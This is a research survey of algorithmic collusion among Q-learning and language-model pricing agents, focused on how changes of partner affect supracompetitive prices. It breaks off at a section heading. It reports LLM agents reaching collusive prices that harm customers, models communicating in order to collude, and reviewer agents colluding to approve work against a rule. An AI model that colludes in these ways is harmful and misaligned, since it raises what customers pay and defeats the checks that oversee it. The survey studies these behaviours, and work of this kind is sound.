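# Algorithmic collusion among learning agents and the effect of changing partners

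## What algorithmic collusion is, and the ways partners can change

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software sets prices above the competitive level without anyone having agreed on them. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Some pricing programs follow fixed rules and others learn by trial and error. Firms have also begun to try out agents built on large language models.

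Economists have long distinguished explicit collusion, in which firms communicate and agree on a price, from tacit collusion, in which they don't communicate. In tacit collusion, each firm keeps its price high because it sees that its rival's restraint depends on its own. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, class algorithmic collusion as tacit, with learning programs producing high prices that no programmer asked for.

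Researchers disagree on how broadly to define collusion. Calvano and colleagues require both a high price and a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each seller an incentive to keep the price up. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use the term for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms reach without human design. A supracompetitive price is one above the price that sellers would set if each simply maximised its own current profit. The broader definition makes experiments easier to compare because it can be applied before anyone has tested what caused the outcome.

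In most of these experiments, the same sellers compete from the first period to the last. In a real market, a firm may switch to another pricing program, retrain the one it has, or meet a rival it has never priced against. Whether high prices survive such a change depends on what was keeping them high.

### The standard test market

Many of the experiments take place in one artificial market, which Calvano and colleagues used and others have since copied. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In every period both set a price at the same moment, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 follows what economists call logit demand:

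q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and a measures the quality of the products. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. μ measures how different the products are, and as it approaches zero, customers care about price alone. The usual values are a = 2, μ = 0.25 and a cost c of 1 per unit, so seller 1 earns a profit of (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

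The two benchmarks are the Nash price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) derives both for this market. When both sellers charge the same price and each serves a share q, the Nash price satisfies p = c + μ/(1 − q) and the monopoly price satisfies p = c + μ/(1 − 2q). The formulas differ because a seller acting alone gains by taking a customer from its rival, while a single owner of both products does not. Solving them gives a Nash price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92.

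The temptation to undercut follows from the same demand formula. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and seller 1 then picks whatever price earns it most in the next period:

| Situation | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
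| Seller 1 undercuts for one period | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Undercutting raises seller 1's profit by about a fifth and leaves seller 2 worse off than under ordinary competition. The high price hurts customers. About 27 percent of them buy nothing at the monopoly price, compared with about 6 percent at the Nash price.

To compare results, researchers use a collusion index, written Δ, which gives the share of the gap between Nash profit and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

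Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the Nash profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. A profit of 0.30 gives (0.30 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.67. The sellers have captured two thirds of what a perfect cartel could add.

Several studies calculate the index Δ from prices instead of profits, and the two versions can differ considerably. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports a mean price of 1.646, which is 38 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. If both sellers charged exactly that price, Δ calculated from their profits would be about 0.57. A positive Δ also does not by itself show that sellers have learned anything. In the version of the market that Arslan, Kim and Xiao use in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), sellers that pick prices at random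 score 0.38 because most of the available prices are above the Nash price.

### How a learning seller sets its price

Most of the evidence concerns Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimated long-run values. The table has a row for each situation and a column for each price the seller may charge. The baseline of Calvano and colleagues has 15 possible prices, from about 1.43 to 1.97, and the situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. The table therefore has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The program starts with no information about demand, costs or the existence of a rival.

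After each period the program corrects one cell, the one for the situation it was in (s) and the price it charged (p):

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × best Q(s′)]

The learning rate α sets how much new experience overrides old. The discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts, π is the profit just earned, and best Q(s′) is the highest value in the row for the next situation. Calvano and colleagues use α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 in their main experiment. With these values, if a cell holds 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best value in the next row is 5.20, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. The entry rises because the price turned out slightly better than the table's estimate, and the seller becomes slightly more likely to charge it again in that situation.

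A program that always chose the price rated highest in its table would never test the others, so it also explores by sometimes picking a price at random. The probability of a random pick starts at one and shrinks as exp(−βt), where t counts the periods. With β at 0.000004, the program still picks at random two times in three after 100,000 periods, and about one time in fifty after a million.

Q-learning is proven to find the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment, under certain conditions. The proof does not apply to two sellers, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Researchers therefore run simulations to see what the sellers learn. Calvano and colleagues stop when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row, which typically takes several hundred thousand to several million periods. Their sellers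 mostly end up charging well above the Nash price.

A language-model agent chooses its price differently. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the program prompts the model in every period, in ordinary language, to maximise the user's long-run profit. The prompt includes the unit cost, a price ceiling, and a record of both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. It also includes notes on plans and insights that the agent wrote one period earlier. The model replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. The prompt does not include the demand formula or reveal that the competitor is also a machine.

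The language model does not change between periods. What the agent has learned about its market is stored in the text of the prompt, whereas a Q-learner's experience is stored in its table. Replacing an agent or wiping its memory is therefore a different operation for the two kinds of agent.

### The forced-deviation test

Two sellers might both charge 1.80 because each has learned that a cut brings retaliation, or because neither has discovered that a cut would pay. To try to tell these cases apart, Calvano and colleagues wait until both sellers have settled, then force one of them to charge a lower price for a single period. The other seller responds according to its table. From the next period on, the first seller sets its own price again, and the researchers follow both prices and add up what the cut earned or cost the seller that made it.

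When a pair has settled at 1.78 and one seller is forced to cut its price, the other lowers its own by about 13 percent in the following period, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole sequence, the cut costs the seller that made it 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a reward-punishment pattern, in which rivals respond to a price cut by temporarily lowering their prices and then returning to the high price.

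That reading is open to dispute, because a seller who isn't trying to punish anyone would also respond to a price cut. In the market above, if seller 1 drops from 1.925 to 1.66 and seller 2 expects it to stay there, seller 2's most profitable reply in the next period is about 1.55. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, makes the general point that a reply that costs the retaliating firm nothing in the short run may be no more than the selfish competitive response. Arslan and colleagues correct for this. They run an undisturbed copy of the same pair alongside the disturbed one, work out how far a short-sighted seller would have lowered its price, and count only the reduction beyond that as enforcement.

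A single forced price cut is a useful first test, but it is weak evidence that a threat keeps the price up. The return to the old price of 1.925 seems to strengthen the evidence, since a seller that cared only about current profit would have no reason to go back up. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites earlier work in which the whole pattern (the rival cuts, prices recover, the deviation loses money) came from strategies that were neither in equilibrium nor reward-punishment schemes. To rule such cases out, a researcher would have to check every possible deviation by either seller. The earlier work did this for a market with two prices, but with 15 prices there are too many cases to check.

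Prices of this kind pose a more basic difficulty for competition law, because a violation generally requires an agreement. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the American approach for over a century has been to ban backroom deals and expect fair prices to follow. Tacit collusion is legal in most jurisdictions, as Bichler and colleagues note. An investigator who obtained the records of the sellers described here would find no messages between them and no instruction to coordinate, only a program told to maximise profit. Even a clear result on the forced-deviation test would establish a learned strategy rather than an agreement.

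### Five changes that "turnover" can mean

Studies that change the sellers' partners do so in at least five ways.

A firm may train its program in a simulator and then release it into a market where the rival's program learned somewhere else. The rival is then a stranger, an agent trained with other partners. Calvano and colleagues imitate this by splitting up pairs that have settled and matching their members with new partners. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) develops this into a general method that compares how a learned strategy performs in the context where it arose and in a different one. The experiment tests whether an agent can use with one rival what it learned with another. It may not be able to, since each pair of Q-learners settles on its own prices and treats any departure from them as a breach. A seller used to a price of 1.78 may respond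 to a stranger's 1.85 with a price cut. The outcome also depends on whether the agents keep learning after the switch, because a collapse in prices may be temporary if they do.

With rematching, agents change partners during training, before they have settled on a strategy. Arslan and colleagues train four agents under two conditions. In one, each agent keeps the same partner for the whole run. In the other, the program re-pairs the agents at random after every episode, which lasts 50 rounds on average. The comparison helps show whether high prices form in the first place when partners change.

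A third possibility is that one participant leaves after high prices or some other joint misconduct has already formed. A newcomer with no training in this market and no memory of it replaces that participant, while the other agent keeps everything it has learned. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests this with language-model agents that check each other's work instead of setting prices, and collude by approving it in breach of a rule. The question is whether the agent that stays keeps up its conduct and whether the newcomer picks it up. This differs from the random entry and exit that Calvano and colleagues simulate, in which the same outside firm returns repeatedly with its table intact and the number of sellers changes each time.

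A reset keeps the same agents but erases some or all of what they have learned. For a Q-learner, that would mean overwriting the table. For a language-model agent, it means deleting text, so Cahyono can remove the chat record, the private reflections or the reasons given for past rewards separately to see which of them the behaviour depends on. Replacing an agent with another that runs on the same model is the same operation as resetting it. Cahyono replaces an agent by wiping its memory and keeping its name, which differs from a full reset only in that the partner keeps its memory.

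In a mixed market, the sellers run different models or algorithms, or pursue different objectives, and there may be no turnover. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pair a patient agent with a short-sighted one, an agent that has ample market data with one that has little, a large model with a smaller one, and a language model with a Q-learner. They vary which agents are in the market but don't change them once play has begun. Mixing and replacement can also occur together, as when Cahyono brings in a replacement that runs on a different model from the remaining agent.

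A result about one kind of partner change does not carry over to another. If prices collapse when two trained agents that have never met are paired, the cause is a clash between their learned habits. An untrained agent has no such habits, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one replaced either of them. Even if constant rematching keeps prices low during training, a single change of partner may not lower them once they are high. A market may also stay competitive because a language model and a Q-learner cannot coordinate, but that is little evidence about what happens when one copy of a model replaces another copy of the same model. The kind of agent matters too, since a Q-learner that loses its partner still has its table, while a language-model agent that loses its history has only the model and its instructions.

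## Simulations in which the same sellers always meet

Much of the concern about learning algorithms and prices goes back to simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. They concluded that their findings "should probably ring an alarm bell" for competition policy. Other researchers let the sellers take turns, replaced the Q-learners with language models, or disputed whether the sellers learn to collude at all. The main studies all kept the same sellers together throughout.

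### Q-learners in the standard market

Each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions, each with a new pair of Q-learners. At the start, every entry in a seller's table equals what that price would earn in the long run against a rival that picks prices at random. Calvano and colleagues ran the experiment for 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades. The average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across these combinations and was 0.85 in the main experiment. Prices rarely reached the monopoly price.

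Training takes a long time. In the main experiment, a seller visits each of its 3,375 cells about 20 times through random exploration alone. With mid-range settings, a pair needs 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would be about eight years for sellers that change their prices every five minutes. But profits start to rise well before then, so some of the harm could come much earlier.

Outcomes also vary a lot between sessions, which the averages don't show. The two sellers start out identical, but they end up charging the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In another 37 percent, both prices are constant but different. In the rest, prices cycle, usually between two levels.

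Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time:

| Market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Three sellers, with longer exploration and a lower learning rate | about 0.75 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.50 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Demand rises and falls at random (largest shocks) | 0.70 |
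| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

In theory, collusion is harder with more sellers, and Δ falls as sellers are added. Part of the fall comes from poorer learning, because a third seller increases the table from 3,375 cells to around 50,000, and a fourth increases it to more than 750,000. When the sellers explore for longer, they recover some of the lost profit.

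Unequal costs reduce collusion less than economists might have expected. Two firms with different costs must settle both how high to set prices and how to divide the profit, which many regard as very difficult without communication. The Q-learners settle on a division that favours the higher-cost seller. Joint profit would be larger if the lower-cost seller took more of the market, but that seller has no way to compensate its rival, and this accounts for part of the fall in Δ.

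Random entry and exit weaken collusion the most. The outside firm stays in the market for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average before it leaves. Fewer than 10 percent of sessions end with each seller playing its best reply to the other, and a sizable share of price cuts are profitable. This is the closest the original simulations come to turnover during training, but the sellers also have a larger table to fill and a less predictable market, and Calvano and colleagues attribute the result to the combination.

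In the main experiment, more than 95 percent of forced price cuts cost the seller money. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival replied with about 1.54 whether the cut was small or large. Under the demand formula, its most profitable reply for that period would have been about 1.59 after a cut to 1.74 and 1.46 after a cut to 1.43. The rival therefore priced slightly below the most profitable reply after the small cut and above it after the large one. This looks more like a temporary end to restraint than an attack that sacrifices profit, but it is enough to make the cut unprofitable.

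### Sellers that take turns

A real pricing program can often see its rival's current price before it changes its own. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore let two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Each price lasts two periods, and a seller bases its choice only on its rival's current price. There are seven possible prices. The products are identical, so the cheaper seller takes the whole market.

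After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, in which profits exceed a competitive benchmark and neither seller could gain by changing its strategy alone. The sellers earned the full monopoly profit in 241 of those runs. When one seller in these 241 runs was forced to cut its price, prices spiralled downward before returning to the monopoly level, and that seller lost more than it had gained from the cut.

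When Klein allowed 25 prices, almost no runs ended in an equilibrium, although average profits stayed above the benchmark. Prices fell in small steps until one seller raised its price sharply, and then the undercutting began again. In each pair, the same seller always made this costly increase, while its rival kept undercutting and earned more.

### Language-model sellers

Q-learners need so much costly experimentation that few firms would want to use them in this form. A language model comes already trained, and Fish and colleagues tested whether it would also reach high prices in the standard market. They first had five models each set prices as a monopolist. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, so they used it for the main experiment. Each run lasted 300 periods, and they measured prices and profits over the last 50.

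The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs for each. Both instruct the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different pricing strategies. The first adds that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. The second adds that pricing below the competitor will typically increase sales, and allows risky or aggressive experiments. Neither prompt contains a suggestion to collude or retaliate.

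Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices, but the first (the profit prompt) led to much higher ones than the second (the volume prompt). With the volume prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit corresponds to a Δ of about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. A merchant could write either prompt in good faith without expecting the choice to affect what customers pay. The results held when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand or made one product better than the other. Wording also mattered in auctions. Bidders told in their prompt that lower bids bring higher profits kept 11.5 percent of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6 percent for bidders told that higher bids win more often.

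Instructions can also fail to have the expected effect. In a version of the volume prompt, Fish and colleagues told agents that profit sooner is always better than profit later. The average price stayed at about 1.69, although in theory it should have fallen, because an impatient seller has less to lose from future retaliation. The agents' written plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

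The plans suggest why the agents avoid cutting prices. Of the 88,419 sentences the agents wrote in the main experiment, 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early period of each run, replaced the agent's plans with a warning about price wars, deleted its notes on insights, and had it set the price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. They deleted the insights in both cases, so the deletion cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

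This is good evidence that the plans influence the price, but it explains only part of the result. The inserted warning moves prices by less than a tenth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, and only about one sentence in 370 mentions a price war.

The evidence that the agents punish each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on its rival's previous price, without forcing any price cuts. When the rival cuts its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit prompt lowers its own by about 0.01 in the next period, and an agent with the volume prompt by about 0.002. A seller in this market that cared only about current profit would lower its price by about 0.04. Fish and colleagues consider the agents' responses consistent with a reward-punishment pattern, but it is hard to regard them as punishment when they are smaller than a short-sighted competitor's.

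In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit prompt on GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The average profit gives a Δ of about 0.43. Δ would have been nearly 0.90 if both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, so their prices must have been unequal or varied a great deal. The newer model still prices well above the Nash level, but it earns less profit from high prices than GPT-4 did. In separate work, the same researchers found this tendency to varying degrees in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. They also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

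### Collusion or a failure to compete

A 2008 simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak shows why researchers argue about the cause of high prices. Its Q-learners chose how much to produce and held back output, which raises prices. They held back even more when they had no memory or no concern for future profit, so the threat of retaliation cannot have been the reason. Klein concludes that such outcomes may be spurious rather than collusive.

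Calvano and colleagues ran the same check in their market. Without memory, their sellers earned only slightly more than they would by charging the lowest available price above the Nash price, which gives a Δ of about 0.12. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16. They argue that the sellers learn to compete when competition is the only rational strategy, and that the high prices elsewhere must therefore come from genuine collusion.

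The check supports their case but does not prove it. Removing the sellers' memory also reduces each seller's table from 3,375 cells to 15, which makes learning far easier. Lowering the discount factor changes how quickly new experience replaces old, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledge. Prices might have fallen partly because the sellers learned better, not only because threats no longer worked.

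The most detailed criticism comes from den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*. They reduce the market to two prices, Nash and monopoly. Each seller then has only 16 possible strategies, and it becomes possible to check every pair. They find three equilibria, and count how often 1,000 simulated pairs end up in each:

| Strategy of both sellers | When a seller charges the monopoly price | Share of pairs |
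|---|---|---|
| All defect | Never | 3.6% |
| Grim trigger | Only if both charged it in the last period | 2.4% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | If both charged the same price in the last period, high or low | 41% |
| Any other combination | Varies | about 53% |

Win-stay, lose-shift deters undercutting. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price earns 0.368 instead of 0.338. In the next period both sellers charge the Nash price and earn 0.223, and after that both return to the monopoly price. The seller gains 0.030 and then loses 0.115, so a patient seller does better not to undercut. However, more than half of the pairs end up with strategies that are not in equilibrium, and some of these pairs charge high prices anyway. From this, den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learners do not systematically learn to collude. They also argue that strategies without any collusive scheme can produce the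 price war and recovery that follow when one seller is forced to cut its price.

With 15 prices, about half of the sessions in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues end in an equilibrium, in which neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. Den Boer and colleagues object that this figure doesn't show how many of the equilibria involve punishment. But the average Δ in those sessions is 0.85, and at such prices a seller could raise its current profit by undercutting. Since undercutting wouldn't raise its total profit, the rival's later prices must take away the gain, which answers the objection for about half of the sessions.

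The other half of the sessions, which did not reach an equilibrium, are more awkward for Calvano and colleagues. Their figures imply an average Δ of about 0.84 in these sessions, almost the same as in those that did reach one. High prices evidently do not require strategies that are fully in equilibrium. The sellers do come close, since over all sessions they forgo only 0.2 percent of the profit they could have earned, often because the ideal price lies between two steps on the price grid. Even so, we cannot tell from a high Δ whether a session reached an equilibrium. If both sellers charged 1.58, the best fixed price against a rival that picks at random, Δ would be about 0.38 without any punishment.

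den Boer and colleagues also explain why training takes so long. While a rival is still pricing mostly at random, it does not reward restraint, and no strategy based on rewards and punishments can be a best reply. In their two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only after 12,308 periods, when the probability of a random pick has fallen to 29 percent. Both sellers then have to try the high price at the same time, and do so often enough for both tables to favour it. If exploration fades faster, the wait is shorter but there are fewer such coincidences. The share of pairs that end in one of the two collusive equilibria falls from 55 percent with the slowest schedule to 1 percent with the fastest.

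Their last objection is that a firm would do badly with this kind of program because a simple alternative can outperform it. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 100 periods counts for less than 1 percent of the total it is trying to maximize, and in those first 100 periods it prices almost entirely at random. The 0.2 percent loss that Calvano and colleagues report applies only to sellers whose strategies have already settled. Both sides can be right, since the finished strategies are hard to exploit but no firm would want to learn them in a live market. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms would train their programs in a simulator first, which helps only if the strategies still work against the rival the firm meets afterwards.

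Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin found similarly high prices in a simulated market modelled on energy trading. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin suspect that too little exploration is one cause, since a seller that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a price cut would raise its profit. The results of Calvano and colleagues count against the simplest version of this argument, because longer exploration led, up to a point, to higher profits and more sessions in equilibrium. These results do not rule out that a different kind of exploration would restore competition. The sellers in that study settle only once random experiments have almost stopped, so they have had little chance to test price cuts against the rival's final strategy.

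John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes examine what a seller learns from each period. According to the summary by den Boer and colleagues, prices become competitive if a Q-learner also calculates what the prices it did not charge would have earned, and updates its estimates for those prices too. This seriously limits the original finding, because a modest change in the program can remove the high prices. It is less clear that firms could make the change, since they would need a good estimate of demand at prices they did not charge.

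Experiments with language models also suggest that a basic understanding of demand is not enough to prevent supracompetitive prices. Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and the agents answered yes in all 20 trials with each prompt. Agents with the same prompts still charged supracompetitive prices. However, knowing that a lower price sells more is much less than knowing how much profit each price would have earned.

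The original simulations still produced high prices, but these arguments weaken the claim that punishment always sustains those prices. Some of the high prices may instead come from spontaneous coupling, in which two learners' value estimates rise together because both learn from the same sequence of prices.

### Whether the high price belongs to an agent or to a pair

When a pair of Q-learners has settled, both sellers' tables have developed from their shared history. A Δ of 0.85 might mean that each seller has learned how to keep prices high with any rival, or that the two have developed habits that work only with each other. Both possibilities produce the same prices as long as the partners stay the same.

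Some results suggest that the habits sellers learn are specific to each pair. Calvano and colleagues average the strategies from all sessions and get an almost flat response with fairly competitive prices, so the strategies of different pairs have little in common. In Klein's price cycles, one seller has learned to raise the price and the other to wait for the increase. If two sellers that had learned to wait met, neither would raise the price, at least until one of them learned something new.

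Language-model agents also set different prices with different partners. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the profit prompt with one that had the volume prompt, both charged supracompetitive prices. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself and earned less than its partner. However, this experiment compared separate pairs and did not move an agent from one partner to another. Calvano and colleagues did that with Q-learners that had already settled, and most of the extra profit disappeared at first.

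## Theory of why a change of partner could end high prices

A change of partner might lower prices for three reasons. The sellers may lose their incentive to avoid undercutting each other, the habits one pair learned may not work in another, or the two sellers may no longer be learning from the same sequence of prices. These explanations lead to different predictions about which kinds of partner change would lower prices.

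### Whether rational sellers would still hold back

Suppose both sellers understand the market and care about future profit. They charge the monopoly price until one undercuts it, then charge the Nash price for as long as they stay together. Economists call this strategy grim trigger. After each period, the pairing ends with probability ρ, in which case each seller gets a new partner that knows nothing about its past.

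Let πᴰ be the most a seller can earn by undercutting the monopoly price for one period, with πᴹ and πᴺ again the monopoly and Nash profits. Undercutting gains πᴰ − πᴹ once. It then costs πᴹ − πᴺ in every later period with the same partner. The next period with that partner carries a weight of δ(1 − ρ), because future profit counts for less and the pairing may have ended. The period after that carries the square of this weight, and so on. When these losses are added up, undercutting does not pay if

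πᴰ − πᴹ ≤ (πᴹ − πᴺ) × δ(1 − ρ) / [1 − δ(1 − ρ)]

which rearranges to

δ(1 − ρ) ≥ (πᴰ − πᴹ) / (πᴰ − πᴺ)

Profits with later partners drop out, since a price cut does not affect them.

In the standard duopoly, the best reply to the monopoly price is about 1.66 and earns 0.412. The right-hand side is therefore (0.412 − 0.3375) / (0.412 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. With δ at 0.95, the monopoly price survives until ρ exceeds about 0.59, where a pairing lasts 1.7 periods on average. Fully rational sellers could therefore sustain the monopoly price even when partners change very often, though this is a calculation from the model, not an experimental result.

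Even faster turnover lowers the highest price the sellers can sustain, but it does not force them down to the Nash price. The same calculation gives a turnover limit of about 0.74 for a price of 1.78 and about 0.90 for a price of 1.60. The limit is higher for the lower price because a seller gains almost nothing by undercutting when the price is close to the Nash price.

Arslan and colleagues re-pair their agents after 50 rounds on average, so ρ is 0.02. The left-hand side is then 0.93, far above 0.39. If turnover this slow lowers prices in an experiment, a loss of incentives is unlikely to be the reason.

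High prices can last if the condition holds, but sellers may not reach them. Charging the Nash price in every period is also an equilibrium, and to keep prices high, each new pair has to start at the high price without discussing it. The calculation also assumes that pairings end at random. If a seller could leave whenever it liked, then however patient it was, it would undercut its partner, move on before the punishment began, and do the same to the next one.

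### When other sellers join in the punishment

If new partners can see the market's history, a seller cannot escape punishment by changing partners. New partners can charge the Nash price whenever they are paired with a seller that has undercut someone before, and they lose no profit by doing so if they expect that seller to charge the Nash price too. The seller's losses then continue after the original pairing ends, so ρ disappears from the condition and only δ ≥ 0.39 remains. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proved a general result of this kind. It showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if every player carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with its conduct.

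Kandori also showed that cooperation can survive when players know only what happened in their own matches. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains the argument for the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. In a market with two prices, cooperating means charging the monopoly price and defecting means charging the Nash price. Each player cooperates until it sees a defection, and from then on defects against everyone. Through this mechanism, called community enforcement, defection spreads through the group until it reaches the player that started it.

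In an example with four sellers in the standard market, each seller can charge only these two prices, and the pairs are redrawn at random every period. Profits are scaled so that a seller earns 0 in a period when both partners charge the Nash price and 1 when both charge the monopoly price. On this scale, undercutting a partner earns 1.27 and being undercut earns −0.92. After one seller cheats, it and its partner both defect. They meet each other in the next period with probability one third. Otherwise, each meets a seller that is still cooperating, and from then on all four defect. With δ at 0.95, the cheat earns about 2.4 in total, compared with 20 if it had kept cooperating.

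The threat works only if a cheated seller starts defecting. It might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection. In this example, one more period of cooperation would lose it 0.48 and gain it an expected 0.27 later, so it defects.

Pei points out that Kandori's result requires an implausibly large loss from being cheated when the group is large, and that a single mistake destroys cooperation for everyone. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved much of this problem by making the punishment milder. In one version, all players see the same random number after each period, and if it is high enough, they all return to cooperating. With the right probability of this return, players are still afraid to defect first but are willing to defect once others have. Sufficiently patient players can then cooperate whatever the exact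 payoffs, and Ellison showed that they can do so even without the shared random number.

Ellison's equilibrium still holds if players make small, independent mistakes. It is less clear what happens if a few players always defect, because the others may stop expecting cooperation after an amnesty. In pricing, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment that these proofs rely on is not automatically a seller's best choice. A seller whose partners mostly still charge 1.925 would earn more by charging 1.66 than by charging the Nash price.

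Camera (2024) notes that research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma covers two extremes, fixed partners and strangers who change every period. Turnover in real markets usually falls in between. Camera studies a norm that combines punishment by the cheated player with periodic punishment by the community. Compared with grim trigger, this norm gives players less reason to cooperate but more reason to carry out the punishment.

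### Firms that revise their pricing programs

A firm may also replace its pricing program while its rival stays the same. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) models two sellers that get chances to revise their algorithms at random times. Each algorithm is a fixed rule that sets a seller's price based on its rival's current price. Between revisions, the two rules respond to each other almost instantly, and a revising firm can quickly work out its rival's rule.

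With two prices there are four possible rules: always charge the Nash price, always charge the monopoly price, copy the rival, or do the opposite of the rival. Suppose firm A always charges the Nash price. If firm B does the same, both keep earning only the Nash profit, so firm B does better to copy firm A. Prices stay low at first, but at its next revision firm A can also switch to copying and start with the monopoly price. Both then charge the monopoly price, and neither gains from a cut that its rival would match at once.

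Lamba and Zhuk prove that, with two prices and logit demand, prices always converge to the monopoly price in the equilibria they study. With more prices, both firms earn at least the Nash profit, and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. Frequent revisions do not prevent these outcomes, since with an interest rate of 5 percent and five revisions a year, a firm discounts profits by only about 1 percent from one revision to the next.

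The result depends on firms looking ahead and responding only to their rival's current rule. When Lamba and Zhuk let firms take earlier history into account, many other outcomes became possible, including conflict. Their model is also a poor guide to what happens when a firm resets a learning program, because a firm in the model chooses its new rule with full knowledge of its rival's, whereas a reset Q-learner has to start learning again.

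### Habits that fit only one partner

A Q-learner chooses prices by following the values in its table, without calculating whether a price cut would be profitable. Once a pair has settled on constant prices, each seller uses only one of its table's 225 rows, and recovering from a forced price cut takes it through a few more. The values in the other rows are largely left over from training, when both sellers were still experimenting. A new partner that charges a different price can therefore put the seller in a situation for which it has learned nothing useful.

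In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, a seller using win-stay, lose-shift and a seller using grim trigger can get stuck in a cycle in which they never both charge the monopoly price. The first charges the monopoly price after any period in which the two prices matched, and the second only after both sellers charged it. Suppose they meet when both have just charged the Nash price. The win-stay, lose-shift seller raises its price and the grim trigger seller does not. Because their prices now differ, both charge the Nash price in the next period, and the cycle starts again.

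The calculated average profit per period is 0.17 for the seller that keeps raising its price, which is less than the Nash profit of 0.22, and 0.30 for the other seller. Δ for the pair is about 0.09. Prices stay high only if both were high when the sellers met. Both sellers would be better off at the monopoly price, and the incentive condition is easily met, but neither strategy can return them to that price.

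Researchers who train several learning agents together call this problem co-adaptation. Arslan and colleagues explain that these researchers measure it with cross-play, in which agents play with partners they did not train with. Training with more partners could help agents learn a habit that the whole group shares. However, earlier research found that agents trained in random pairings still become too specialised to the partners they met.

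A newcomer may disrupt high prices less than a stranger because it has no learned strategy to replace. If the remaining seller's Q-table no longer changes, the newcomer faces a stable environment, in which Q-learning can find the best reply. The best reply to a partner that uses win-stay, lose-shift is to do the same, provided that the newcomer gives enough weight to future profits. A newcomer might therefore learn to keep prices high. If the remaining seller is still learning, however, the newcomer's random experiments could change that seller's strategy before the newcomer has learned it.

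### Value estimates that rise together

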